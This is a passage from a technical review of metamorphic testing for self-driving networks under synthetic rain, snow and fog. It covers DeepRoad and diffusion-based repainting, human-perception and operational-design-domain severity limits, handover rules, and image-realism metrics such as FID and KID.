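Autumn has the same number of reports in rain at every bound from 10 to 40 degrees. If the figures are right, no rainy image changed Autumn's steering angle by between 10 and 40 degrees. For Chauffeur, 639 of the 710 reports lie in that range, as one would expect if rain affects the network by varying amounts.

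Zhang and colleagues do not comment on this. Autumn's output may have jumped to an extreme value and stayed there for a long stretch of video. The count of 5,279 equals 94 percent of the 5,614 images in the shorter drive, so Autumn may have failed on nearly all of that drive and on none of the other. A mistake in the experiment or the table is also possible, although the preprint and the conference paper give the same numbers. In either case, these reports probably have one cause and should not count as separate faults. They make up 79 percent of all reports in rain at the 10-degree bound and 99 percent at the 40-degree bound.

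That cause could be flicker in the translated video. UNIT translates every image separately, so a patch of snow or a blurred tree may look slightly different each time. Before steering, Autumn calculates the optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture between successive images, so it would register this flicker as motion. Rambo, the network behind most of DeepTest's fog reports, also compares successive images. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that Autumn has no memory of earlier images, whereas Chauffeur uses the previous 100. Testing the networks on translated video without flicker could show which explanation is right.

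### The evidence for realism

Zhang and colleagues write that their snowy and rainy scenes can hardly be distinguished from real ones. As evidence, they print examples next to frames from YouTube and let readers judge. They did not ask people to rate the images or calculate a measure of realism, and they concede in the conference paper that this visual comparison is not very objective and that they lacked a good standard. The pictures do look more like real weather than DeepTest's overlays, but a few chosen examples cannot show how many of the 20,826 translations have lost a lane or a car.

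The conference paper adds a second program, meant to run in the car and reject images that the steering network cannot handle. The program uses VGGNet, an object-recognition network, to extract features of content and texture, and compresses them to three numbers per image. It then averages the distances from a new image to the 100 nearest of 600 training images. With a limit of 2.5 on this average, the program rejected all the real rainy images, 85 percent of the real snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones.

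Zhang and colleagues tried this program only on real photographs. Running it on DeepRoad's own images would have been a useful check of their realism. If the generated snow resembles real snow, the program should reject most of it too. Accepting most of the generated images would mean they are closer to the sunny training data than real photographs of snow are.

The two halves of the conference paper also conflict. The metamorphic test treats a changed steering angle in heavy snow as a sign of a fault. The validation program is based on the assumption that a network trained in sunshine is unreliable in snow, and it prompts the driver to take over. If generated and real snow are alike, a car with the validation program would not use the steering network on most of the images behind the 11,635 reports for Autumn.

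### Repainting a driving simulator

Diffusion models have since become the usual way to generate images. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears, usually guided by a written description. Published models are already trained on very large collections of pictures, so a tester can generate images of a dust storm without collecting photographs of one.

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models to add new weather, seasons and places to Udacity's driving simulator. The simulator calculates the car's movement, a generator repaints each camera image, and the driving network steers by the repainted image. This is a closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions determine what it senses next. A failure therefore means that the car left its lane or hit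 something, not just that two steering angles differed.

They compared three strategies:

- In instruction editing, a model called InstructPix2Pix receives the image and a command such as "change season to autumn", and may alter any part of the picture.
- In inpainting, the simulator marks which pixels belong to the road. Stable Diffusion keeps those pixels and paints new surroundings from a description.
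- Inpainting with refinement adds noise to the inpainted picture, at a level of 50 percent, and removes it again with a model that follows the edges in the original image. This blends the old road into the new surroundings but can also change the road.

An automated validity check compared only the road's outline before and after editing. It accepted about 52 percent of the images from instruction editing, 88 percent from inpainting with refinement and 99 percent from inpainting without refinement. This last strategy copies the road from the original image, which nearly guarantees a high rate. It also leaves the road as clear as before, so an image with an inpainted dust storm does not test whether the network can find a lane through dust.

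Baresi and colleagues measured realism by asking people to rate single images from 1 to 5. They used 18 accepted images from each strategy, 18 unaltered simulator images and 18 real photographs. Participants rated instruction editing clearly below the other two strategies, and inpainting with refinement slightly above plain inpainting. Someone looking at a single image can notice odd colors or an implausible tree, but cannot tell how thick the dust over the road should be.

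The diffusion models take 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and successive images can differ drastically, so the models would be useless for a moving car. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN for each strategy and condition to imitate the diffusion model, using 2,000 pairs of original and repainted images. They kept the version whose images were closest to the diffusion model's by Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure. The CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per image, so a test run takes 16.0 minutes instead of 15.7. But survey participants rated the diffusion models' own images, while the driving network receives CycleGAN's imitations, which may be less realistic.

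### Why the least realistic images caused the most failures

Baresi and colleagues tested four lane-keeping networks in nine conditions with each strategy, which makes 108 simulations. They grouped the conditions by their distance from the training images, which they measured by how badly a network trained to redraw those images redrew the new ones. The familiar conditions were sunny, summer and afternoon, the intermediate ones were autumn, desert and winter, and the unfamiliar ones were dust storm, forest and night. The 600 failures were distributed as follows:

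| Strategy | Distance from training images | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 0.074 to 0.218 | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 0.067 to 0.078 | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 0.070 to 0.082 | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's own weather and times of day produced 31 failures, about a twentieth as many, though this comparison does not adjust for the number of runs.

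Instruction editing, the least realistic strategy, caused 69 percent of the failures. Baresi and colleagues give two likely reasons. The edited images may mislead the networks into wrong decisions even when the road has kept its shape, and they are further from the training data. For a developer, a failure on a misleading image is a false report, but a failure on an unfamiliar but possible scene may be a real weakness.

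The figures fit the explanation based on distance quite well. If the two ends of each range belong to the familiar and unfamiliar conditions, as Baresi and colleagues state for instruction editing, the failures in order of increasing distance are 12, 22, 35, 61, 50 and 252. They rise almost steadily, whichever strategy made the images. This does not rule out misleading images, because a distorted picture of an ordinary road is also far from the training data, and the measure cannot distinguish it from a good picture of an unusual road.

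On instruction-edited images, the three convolutional networks, which build up a representation of an image from small patches, failed 107, 104 and 151 times. The fourth network, a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the image directly, failed 49 times. If the images had made driving impossible, it should have failed about as often as the others. Many of the images must therefore have contained enough information to keep the lane, and at least some of the other networks' failures were probably caused by the networks themselves.

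Retraining gives weaker support. After 50 more rounds of training that included the repainted images, the networks misbehaved 35 percent less on average in the simulator's own conditions, and up to 82 percent less in fog. The repainted images may have helped, but part of the gain could come from the extra training itself.

Baresi and colleagues also excluded rain and snow to keep the expected output valid, because a slippery road can change the correct way to drive even if the road looks the same. This removes one source of false reports, but it also excludes both kinds of weather that DeepRoad was built to test. The exclusion isn't fully consistent, because they kept winter on the list, and an editor prompted to make a scene wintry may well put snow on the road.

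They then repeated the experiment in CARLA, a more detailed simulator with traffic and pedestrians. The system under test, InterFuser, uses three cameras and a laser scanner. It committed no infractions in the original scenes, but ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles in the repainted ones. Some of these may be false reports. The repainting did not change the laser data, which may not have matched the weather in the camera images. The validity check required traffic lights to keep their outlines, but a red light and a green one can have the same outline. If CycleGAN changed a light's color, InterFuser may have been right to drive on.

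### Newer image and video models

Testers still need to check each image that newer generators produce. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies and found that common limitations included poor outputs and weak results on subjects that are rare in the training data. The weak results on rare subjects are a serious problem for testers, who mostly want images of rare situations.

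Some studies still do not measure validity. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated altered road images with Stable Diffusion XL. One of their relations adds snow and requires the steering to stay about the same. Their procedure checks that each image fits the operational design domain (ODD), but they do not report how many images passed. They instead evaluated the relations as crash warnings, predicting a crash in the original simulated drive if the network's output changed too much between an image and its altered version.

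The snow relation predicted 141 of 196 crashes and raised 72 false alarms, so 66 percent of its alarms were right. DeepRoad predicted 44 crashes and raised 250 false alarms, so 15 percent of its alarms were right. These percentages overstate the snow relation's advantage, because they include 3,901 cases of normal driving for DeepRoad and only 480 for the snow relation. The snow relation gave a false alarm in 15 percent of its normal cases and DeepRoad in 6 percent. With 3,901 normal cases, the snow relation would have raised about 585 false alarms, and only 19 percent of its alarms would have been right.

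The snow relation raised an alarm before 72 percent of crashes but in only 15 percent of normal cases. A violation on a generated image is therefore still somewhat useful to testers as a sign that the network is having trouble on the original road, but it does not show that the network would crash in snow.

*AutoMT* takes its relations from traffic rules, so a relation can require the car to slow down when the weather changes. This lets it include rain and snow, which Baresi and colleagues excluded. It changes the weather with InstructPix2Pix, the editor used for instruction editing. About half of that editor's images failed Baresi and colleagues' check, though the rate may differ on real photographs. The video model VISTA then generates a short sequence from the edited image and the car's recorded speed, which avoids the flicker caused by editing each frame separately.

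The paper concedes that its test cases may not look fully real, but argues that unsafe behavior is still a valid concern because the added elements, such as pedestrians and signs, come from real data. This is a good argument for pedestrians, since a car should slow down for a person on the road even if the person looks odd. It is less convincing for rain, because generated rain is a fair test only if it hides roughly what real rain would hide.

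*AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines physical and neural models. It starts from an ordinary driving video and uses neural networks to estimate the distance, orientation, color and roughness of every visible surface. Ordinary graphics formulas then add the weather. Snow builds up only on surfaces that face upwards, raindrops disappear behind nearer objects, puddles darken the road and ripple, and street lamps form halos in fog. Finally, a video diffusion model makes the result look like camera footage. It starts from a partly noised version of the computed video and follows that video's edges, which limits how much it can add or change.

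Adding snow to a video takes a little over three minutes and adding fog takes about five, whereas methods that first reconstruct each scene in 3D need up to an hour. Liu, Xiong and colleagues report that the results are comparable in realism and structural consistency to those of purely generative video models.

For metamorphic testing, the main advantage may be that the program controls where the weather appears. DeepRoad's networks may draw a puddle anywhere without recording its position, whereas a program that places the puddles can report where they are. The tester can then require the steering angle to stay the same when a puddle is at the roadside, but not when it is in the middle of the lane.

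## Limiting severity to the conditions a system is built for

The tester still has to decide how strong the weather should be, even when a program controls where it appears. A relation that requires an unchanged output needs an upper limit on severity, since no network can steer by a photograph that fog has turned white. Setting the limit too high produces false failure reports, especially when the tester uses a search that favors the strongest settings, but a limit that is too low hides faults that ordinary bad weather would expose.

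A tester can limit a transformation's severity to the point where people start to misread the image, or where the conditions fall outside the system's operational design domain (ODD).

### Where people start to make mistakes

Hu and colleagues took the human approach. They first needed a common scale for all transformations and images, because the same setting can have opposite effects on two photographs. Brightening a dark photograph can reveal a car, while brightening an already bright one can wash it out. They define the visual change between a source image x and a follow-up image x′ as

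Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′).

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality based on the statistics of natural scenes. It equals 1 when the follow-up is as good as the source and falls towards 0 as the image degrades. Hu and colleagues set Δv to 0 when VIF is above 1, which means the change improved the image, or when another measure indicates that people cannot see the change. The definition covers only changes that weaken the image signal locally or add noise to it, such as blur or dimming, so it does not suit a rotation or an inserted truck.

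About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight transformations, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image, 80,000 in all. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the amount of change at which people did significantly worse.

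They estimated two thresholds for each transformation. The correctness threshold marks where people become less accurate than on the originals. The prediction threshold marks where their answers match those for the originals less often than they do after a negligible change. For photographs from ImageNet, the thresholds were:

| Transformation | Correctness threshold | Prediction threshold |
|---|---|---|
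| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's running text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

The two thresholds for contrast differ widely because accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose people misjudge 5 of 100 originals and 5 of the 100 altered versions, but none of the same ones. Their accuracy is 95 percent both times, yet ten answers have changed.

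For frost, the order is reversed. A tester without labels would use the prediction threshold and allow frost up to 0.91, although people already become less accurate at 0.84. The lower value is the safer limit.

### What the human limit revealed about networks

Hu and colleagues turned the thresholds into requirements for networks. Correctness-preservation compares a network's average accuracy on images altered up to the correctness threshold with its accuracy on the originals. Prediction-preservation compares how often the network keeps its answer on images altered up to the prediction threshold with how often it keeps its answer after a negligible change. Both requirements concern averages, so a single changed answer violates neither.

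None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements at 95 percent confidence, though this sounds worse than it is. To pass, a classifier's loss of accuracy on noisy images plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, lost 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, it would have needed to be about 1.0 point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. It was already right on 99.5 percent of the clean images, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would not have been enough.

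ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are standard benchmarks made of photographs altered at five preset severities. Measured by visual change, ImageNet-C's brightness changes cover a wider range than people tolerate, while its noise, blur and frost cover a narrower one. In CIFAR-10-C, brightness and frost cover a wider range than people tolerate, while contrast and JPEG compression cover a narrower one.

Testing on a narrow range of severity can make a network look better than it is. The network RLAT ranked first of seven on CIFAR-10-C's compressed images, with an accuracy of 99.1 percent. When Hu and colleagues tested it across the whole range of compression that people tolerate, its accuracy was 94.4 percent, and four of the other networks lost less accuracy.

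The thresholds apply only to the task and the kind of image on which people were tested. When Hu and colleagues drew random subsets of 60 percent of their ImageNet data, the results barely changed. But on the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, the correctness threshold for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. A developer of a driving system would need a new experiment with road scenes. It should probably show each image for more than 200 milliseconds, because a driver can watch a shape in the fog for longer than that. It should also include harder objects, because people may still recognize a large car in an image where they can no longer see a distant pedestrian.

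### How standards describe weather and light

An ODD limit needs no experiment with human participants, but it does need numbers. ISO (2023), in its standard 34503, divides environmental conditions into weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity, and asks developers to define the boundary of an ODD objectively. BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), a British specification that informed the ISO standard, suggests units and classes:

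| Condition | Measure | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimeters per hour | Light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | Visibility | Light above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog | Visibility in meters | None |
| Light | Lux | Day above 2,000, night below 1 |

BSI withdrew this version in March 2025. Its successor, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

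The 2020 version includes the ODD of a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. That ODD allowed rain up to 10 millimeters an hour, light and moderate snow, and driving by day and night. Tremblay and colleagues' synthetic rain of 200 millimeters an hour is 20 times the rain limit.

A rain limit is incomplete without its averaging period, which BSI requires developers to state. Ten minutes of rain at 60 millimeters an hour, followed by 50 dry minutes, averages 10 millimeters an hour over the full hour. If the limit is between those two rates, a test image of the downpour is inside the ODD when rain is averaged over an hour but outside it when rain is averaged over a minute. The rain in a rendered image corresponds to the rate at one moment, so the tester has to know which average the developer meant.

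Regulations may leave the numerical limit on severity to the manufacturer. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It lists "inclement weather" among the events that require the driver to take over, but gives no figure to define it. The manufacturer has to declare when the car will ask the driver to take over, so a tester can look for a usable limit in that declaration.

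### Converting visibility into fog density

BSI measures fog by the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam from a standard lamp loses all but 5 percent of its light. In the fog equation, the share of light that remains after d meters is exp(−β·d). The visibility V therefore satisfies

exp(−β·V) = 0.05, which gives V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β.

If an ODD ends at a visibility of 150 meters, the tester may set β to at most 3/150 = 0.02 per meter. The table shows how much light from a car reaches the camera at this limit and at other densities:

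| Visibility | β (per meter) | Car at 20 m | Car at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.006 | 89% | 62% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 67% | 20% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 55% | 9% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 30% | 0.8% |

Mohamed and Huang's thickest fog, with a visibility of 50 meters, is three times as dense as this ODD allows, so a network that fails only in that fog has not failed within its ODD.

The limit applies to all the fog in the photograph, including any present before the transformation. If the source photograph was taken in haze with a visibility of 500 meters, the haze already accounts for 0.006 of the permitted 0.02, so the tester can add only 0.014.

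The conversion works for cameras but not directly for laser scanners. BSI points out that visibility describes human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, whereas automotive laser scanners use infrared. The tester needs a separate estimate of how strongly the same fog weakens the laser.

The Olympic Park ODD excluded heavy snow, so visibility had to be at least 500 meters, and a snowfall that almost hides a car at 80 meters would have been outside it. Visibility describes only the snow in the air, and the ODD limited snow on the ground separately, to "small depths". A tester cannot convert that into a setting without asking what depth the developer meant.

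### Settings without a physical unit

Image libraries often control fog with a number from 0 to 1 or a level from 1 to 5. Testers can compare such a setting with a limit in the operational design domain (ODD) only after working out which visibility distance it corresponds to, and some effects don't correspond to any.

The uniform gray overlay that keeps 30 percent of the photograph everywhere affects a car at 20 meters as fog with β = 0.06 would, a visibility of 50 meters. For a car at 80 meters, it matches fog with β = 0.015, a visibility of 200 meters. If the minimum visibility is set at 150 meters, the overlay is far too thick for the near car but acceptable for the far one. Moving the slider cannot fix this, because the overlay ignores distance.

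To calibrate an effect that does take distance into account, a tester can apply one setting to photographs with known distances, measure how much contrast dark objects keep at several distances, and calculate β from each measurement. If the values roughly agree, the setting corresponds to a visibility of 3/β. If they differ as much as they do for the overlay, the effect can't be matched to a visibility in meters, and the tester should not use it to check behavior at an ODD limit.

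Darkening a finished photograph does not correspond to any particular light level unless the tester also knows the exposure settings. Cameras lengthen the exposure as the light fades, so a street can look almost equally bright at 2,000 lux and at 20,000. Darkening also leaves out the extra noise that a camera records in dim light.

Generative models usually offer even less control. Baresi and colleagues chose their conditions from the scenery and environment categories in ISO's standards, but a category such as "dust storm" does not limit how thick the dust may be. Their instruction-based editor has two settings without physical units, one for how strongly to follow the instruction and one for how much of the original picture to preserve. Turning up the first strengthens the edit but can also change the road.

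### An ODD check built into the test generator

The 2025 framework by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from DeepRoad's, makes compliance with the ODD part of the metamorphic relation. It uses a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. They describe an ODD as a set of constraints on infrastructure, environment, operation, time and connectivity. The environment consists of weather, lighting, visibility and temperature. The set of permitted images is

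I_ODD = {x ∈ I | V(x, c) = true for every constraint c in the ODD},

where I is the set of all images and V is a function that checks an image against a constraint. The relation applies only if both the source and the follow-up belong to I_ODD. The procedure checks the planned transformation, generates an image and checks the result. If the image fails, the procedure generates another.

This is the right structure for a fair test, but it depends on V, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how to compute V. They give no limits for visibility or rainfall and no method for estimating either from a picture. Some of their constraints, such as those on air temperature and the quality of a data connection, cannot be checked from a picture.

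Their experiment does limit the change by running the image generator at a "transformation strength" of 0.2, which keeps the result fairly close to the source, and by telling it to avoid "distorted" or "unrealistic" content. Neither measure ensures that the snow stays within a given ODD. With a physical fog model, however, V can be as simple as checking that β ≤ 0.02 before generating the image.

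### Where the human limit and the ODD disagree

An image can be within the limit of human recognition but outside the conditions a system is built for. People recognize cars in JPEG images up to a visual change of 0.94, but a car's camera may never compress its images that heavily. For such a car, a failure at that level would be a false report.

The ODD can also include conditions in which the image no longer contains enough information to determine the correct output. At a visibility of 150 meters, only 6 percent of the light from a car 140 meters away reaches the camera. The scene is inside the ODD, but a person might not find the car in the photograph, so a relation that requires the network to find it could be unfair.

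A camera image and a driver's view can also differ. A driver facing a low sun may still see a pedestrian who is lost in a white area of the photograph. Hu and colleagues' participants saw only the photographs, so their thresholds reflect what is visible in the image, not what a driver would have seen on the road. To meet the standard of a competent driver in that situation, a system may need a better camera, and testing the network alone would not reveal that need.

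A system can also detect things that people cannot. A laser scanner works in the dark, so if the ODD includes night driving, a tester who stopped at the human limit would skip a test that the complete system should pass. A network may find a faint car in synthetic fog that people miss, because a computer can distinguish small differences in brightness. But if the network misses the car too, that is weak evidence of a fault.

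For a camera-based relation, a tester should therefore normally stay within both limits. For other sensors, the tester has to replace the human limit with an estimate of what the sensor can measure.

### Combined conditions

Two transformations that are each within the ODD can fall outside it when combined. Suppose an ODD allows rain up to 50 millimeters an hour and visibility down to 150 meters. Fog with a visibility of 170 meters has a coefficient β of 0.0176. According to Tremblay and colleagues' formula, rain at 50 millimeters an hour adds 0.0043, which alone would leave a visibility of about 700 meters. The fractions of light that pass through the fog and the rain multiply, so the coefficients add up to 0.0219. This reduces visibility to about 137 meters, which is outside the ODD.

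An ODD can also make one condition depend on another. In BSI's example, a system may drive at up to 70 miles an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. Suppose a tester records a drive at 70 and adds light rain to the video. The ODD allows that speed and rain separately but not together, so the tester cannot require the car to keep its speed.

Human limits have the same weakness because Hu and colleagues measured each transformation separately. Their data don't show how much frost people tolerate on an image that is already blurred. A tester can calculate the visual change of the combined image, but it is unclear whether to compare it with the threshold for frost (0.84) or blur (0.98). Searches that combine several transformations, as DeepTest's does, need thresholds measured on combinations.

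### Required behavior at and beyond the boundary

Testers can still include weather more severe than the upper limit. ISO notes that a car will often meet conditions outside its ODD in the area where it operates, and recommends testing inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it. Outside the ODD, the expected output becomes a handover to a driver or a safe stop.

The boundary needs a tolerance, because a car can only estimate visibility. If its estimates may be wrong by 20 percent either way, a car that should hand over below 150 meters may do so at a true visibility anywhere between about 125 and 188 meters. In terms of β, the tester should require normal driving below 0.016 and a handover above 0.024, and accept either in between.

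A metamorphic relation can check the handover even if the tester does not know the exact limit. If the system issues a takeover request in fog of a certain density, it should also issue one in the same scene with thicker fog. A system that issues a request at a visibility of 140 meters but not at 60 meters violates this relation. A system that always issues a request satisfies it, so the tester still needs to check for unnecessary requests well inside the ODD.

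A system may still have to steer after it leaves its ODD. Under UN Regulation No. 157, it must request a handover as soon as it detects an unplanned event such as bad weather, and keep operating while it waits. If the driver does not respond, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning an emergency stop, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 meters in that time. Braking at 4 meters per second squared, normally the maximum under the regulation for this stop, takes another 163 meters. A car that enters a fog bank at 130 km/h may therefore have to steer safely for more than 500 meters in fog thicker than its ODD allows, though it may slow down earlier. A dangerous steering angle in that fog can still be a fault, even though requesting a handover is correct.

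The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they are approved under the UN's new rules for automated driving. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, raises questions about when a feature should switch off after leaving its ODD. A tester therefore has to check which rules apply to the car before writing a relation for the handover.

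Testing such a relation also requires running the complete driving system, including the part that monitors the ODD, on a sequence in which the fog thickens. A steering network outputs only an angle, so it cannot request a handover, and a single foggy photograph cannot show whether the car stops safely 20 seconds later.

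## Distance metrics between real and generated images

A visibility limit in meters restricts how thick the fog in an image may be, but it doesn't ensure that the image resembles a photograph of such fog. Researchers usually measure this resemblance with a single number, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones. Baresi and colleagues used such a distance to choose among versions of their CycleGAN.

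Distributional metrics compare the two sets of images by their features rather than their pixels, because the sets show different scenes. A pretrained network computes the features, which are numbers that describe each image's content and texture. The usual choice is Inception-v3, which was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and gives 2,048 features per image. Each set becomes a cloud of points in 2,048 dimensions, and the metric measures how much the two clouds differ.

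### Fréchet Inception Distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which describes each cloud only by its mean and covariance:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r·Σ_g)^½).

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and the generated images, and ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. The covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g, each 2,048 by 2,048, show how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The exponent ½ denotes the matrix square root, which gives Σ_r·Σ_g when multiplied by itself.

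If the features of the real images and those of the generated images each follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to form the other. Valle and colleagues use a different measure, also called the Fréchet distance, to compare robot paths.

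With a single feature, the covariance matrices shrink to the variances σ_r² and σ_g², and the trace term becomes σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_r·σ_g. The formula simplifies to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

Suppose FID is computed on a single feature that measures haziness. Real foggy photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the generated ones have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. FID is then 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The generated fog is too thick on average, which contributes 1, and varies too little between images, which contributes 0.25. A tester who knows only the total cannot tell how much each error contributed.

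### Kernel Inception Distance

FID can be 0 for two very different sets of images because it compares only the mean and covariance of their features. Suppose half the real photographs have a feature value of 1 and the other half −1, while one in five generated images has a value of 2 and the rest have −0.5. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so FID is 0 even though they share no values.

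This could not happen if the features were Gaussian, but real features are not. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam et al., 2024) applied three statistical tests to the Inception features of 30,000 everyday photographs, and all three clearly rejected a Gaussian distribution. This is unsurprising, since a network that separates 1,000 classes should produce many clusters of features rather than one.

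*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which drops the Gaussian assumption. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images are from their features x and y:

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching features and d is the number of features. KID is the average similarity of two real images, plus the average similarity of two generated images, minus twice the average similarity of a real and a generated image. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel.

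With one feature, multiplying out the kernel gives

KID = 3(Δm₁)² + 3(Δm₂)² + (Δm₃)²,

where Δm₁, Δm₂ and Δm₃ are the differences between the two sets' averages of x, x² and x³. In the example above, the averages of x and x² agree, but the average of x³ is 0 for the real images and 1.5 for the generated ones. KID is therefore 2.25, while FID is 0.

KID can also miss differences. *What FID Hides* (2026) shows that KID is zero whenever the two sets of image features have the same moments up to third order. For example, both KID and FID are 0 between a set split evenly between −1 and 1 and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

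### Measures that need a matching photograph

Paired measures compare an image with a reference image of the same scene. The best known is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two images in small windows. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for windows x and y is

SSIM = [2μ_x·μ_y / (μ_x² + μ_y²)] · [2σ_xy / (σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where μ_x and μ_y are the mean brightnesses, σ_x² and σ_y² the variances, and σ_xy the covariance of the two windows' pixels. Identical windows score 1.

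In metamorphic testing, the choice of reference image determines what a metric such as SSIM measures. Suppose synthetic fog keeps 30 percent of the light in an image window and adds pale gray, raising the mean brightness from 0.4 to 0.68 and lowering the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.03. The SSIM between the clear and foggy windows is then about 0.5, even if the fog is physically perfect. SSIM against the source input measures how much the fog changed the picture. To measure realism, the tester needs a photograph of the same scene in real fog. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) notes that simulated datasets typically lack real reference images.

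Even with the right reference, a distance metric can give little weight to small but vital details. Suppose lane markings cover 1 percent of a photograph and are 0.6 brighter than the road. Deleting them causes a mean squared error of 0.01 · 0.6² = 0.0036. Brightening the whole photograph by a harmless 0.06 causes the same error.

Researchers often report both distances between matching images and distances between whole sets of images. *Cam2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds recorded drives in a simulator, compares matching frames by their pixels and neural network features, and whole sets by FID and KID.

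### Twenty missing lanes in a thousand images

A few bad images can have little effect on a distributional metric, because it summarizes the whole set. Suppose one feature measures how clearly lane markings show, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in real snowy photographs. A generator makes 1,000 snowy images, of which 980 match the real ones and 20 have no markings, giving them a value of 0. The mean falls to 0.98 and the standard deviation rises to 0.242, so this feature adds only 0.02² + 0.042² ≈ 0.0022 to FID. It would add the same amount if every image kept its markings but had a value 0.047 lower, for instance because the markings were slightly faint.

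Suppose a steering network fails on 18 of the 20 images without markings and on about 10 of the others, or 1 percent. The images without markings then account for 18 of about 28 failures, or 64 percent. If nothing else in these images shows where the lane is, all 18 are false failure reports.

Random variation between samples can easily hide such a small difference. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) treated random selections of real ImageNet photographs as the output of a perfect generator and compared them with the full collection of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. These scores are close to 41,000 divided by the number of photographs. If the pattern continues, even a perfect generator would score about 40 on a set of 1,000 images.

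A set of 1,000 images is too small to determine a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million different entries. If a tester compares 1,000 snowy images with 5,000 rainy ones, the snow may therefore seem less realistic just because its set is smaller. Using equal numbers doesn't fully solve this, because Jayasumana and colleagues note that the error also depends on the generator. KID's estimator is correct on average at any sample size, so KID suits small test sets better, although it would also hide the 20 images.

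### Features learned from everyday photographs

Neither metric can detect a defect that leaves the Inception-v3 features unchanged. Inception-v3 was trained on about a million images, most with one prominent object, and a network can classify the main object in an image without encoding whether a lane marking is broken.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, showed more than 1,000 people real images and images from 41 generators, and measured realism by how often people confused the two. Except on one dataset of tiny images, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with this error rate. Diffusion models generally made the images people found most realistic, yet FID often ranked older generators ahead of them. In pictures of bedrooms, the Inception features depended mainly on a single object, and in portraits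 they mostly ignored the face.

When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied collection of unlabeled images, the distance agreed much better with people's judgments of realism. Switching between Fréchet and kernel distances hardly changed the rankings, so the choice of features seems to matter more than the distance formula.

Jayasumana and colleagues blame both FID's features and its Gaussian assumption, but their experiment is evidence mainly against the features. They compared an image generator with a version stopped early to lower its quality. Human raters preferred the full version in 92.5 percent of comparisons and the shortened one in 6.9 percent. Yet the shortened version had the better FID (18.42 against 21.40) and the better KID (0.0080 against 0.0105), and KID makes no Gaussian assumption. Their replacement, CMMD, is a kernel distance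 that uses features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The full version correctly scored better on CMMD, but this test covered only one pair of generators. *A-BDD* (2024), a collection of driving photographs with synthetic weather, uses CMMD alongside FID.

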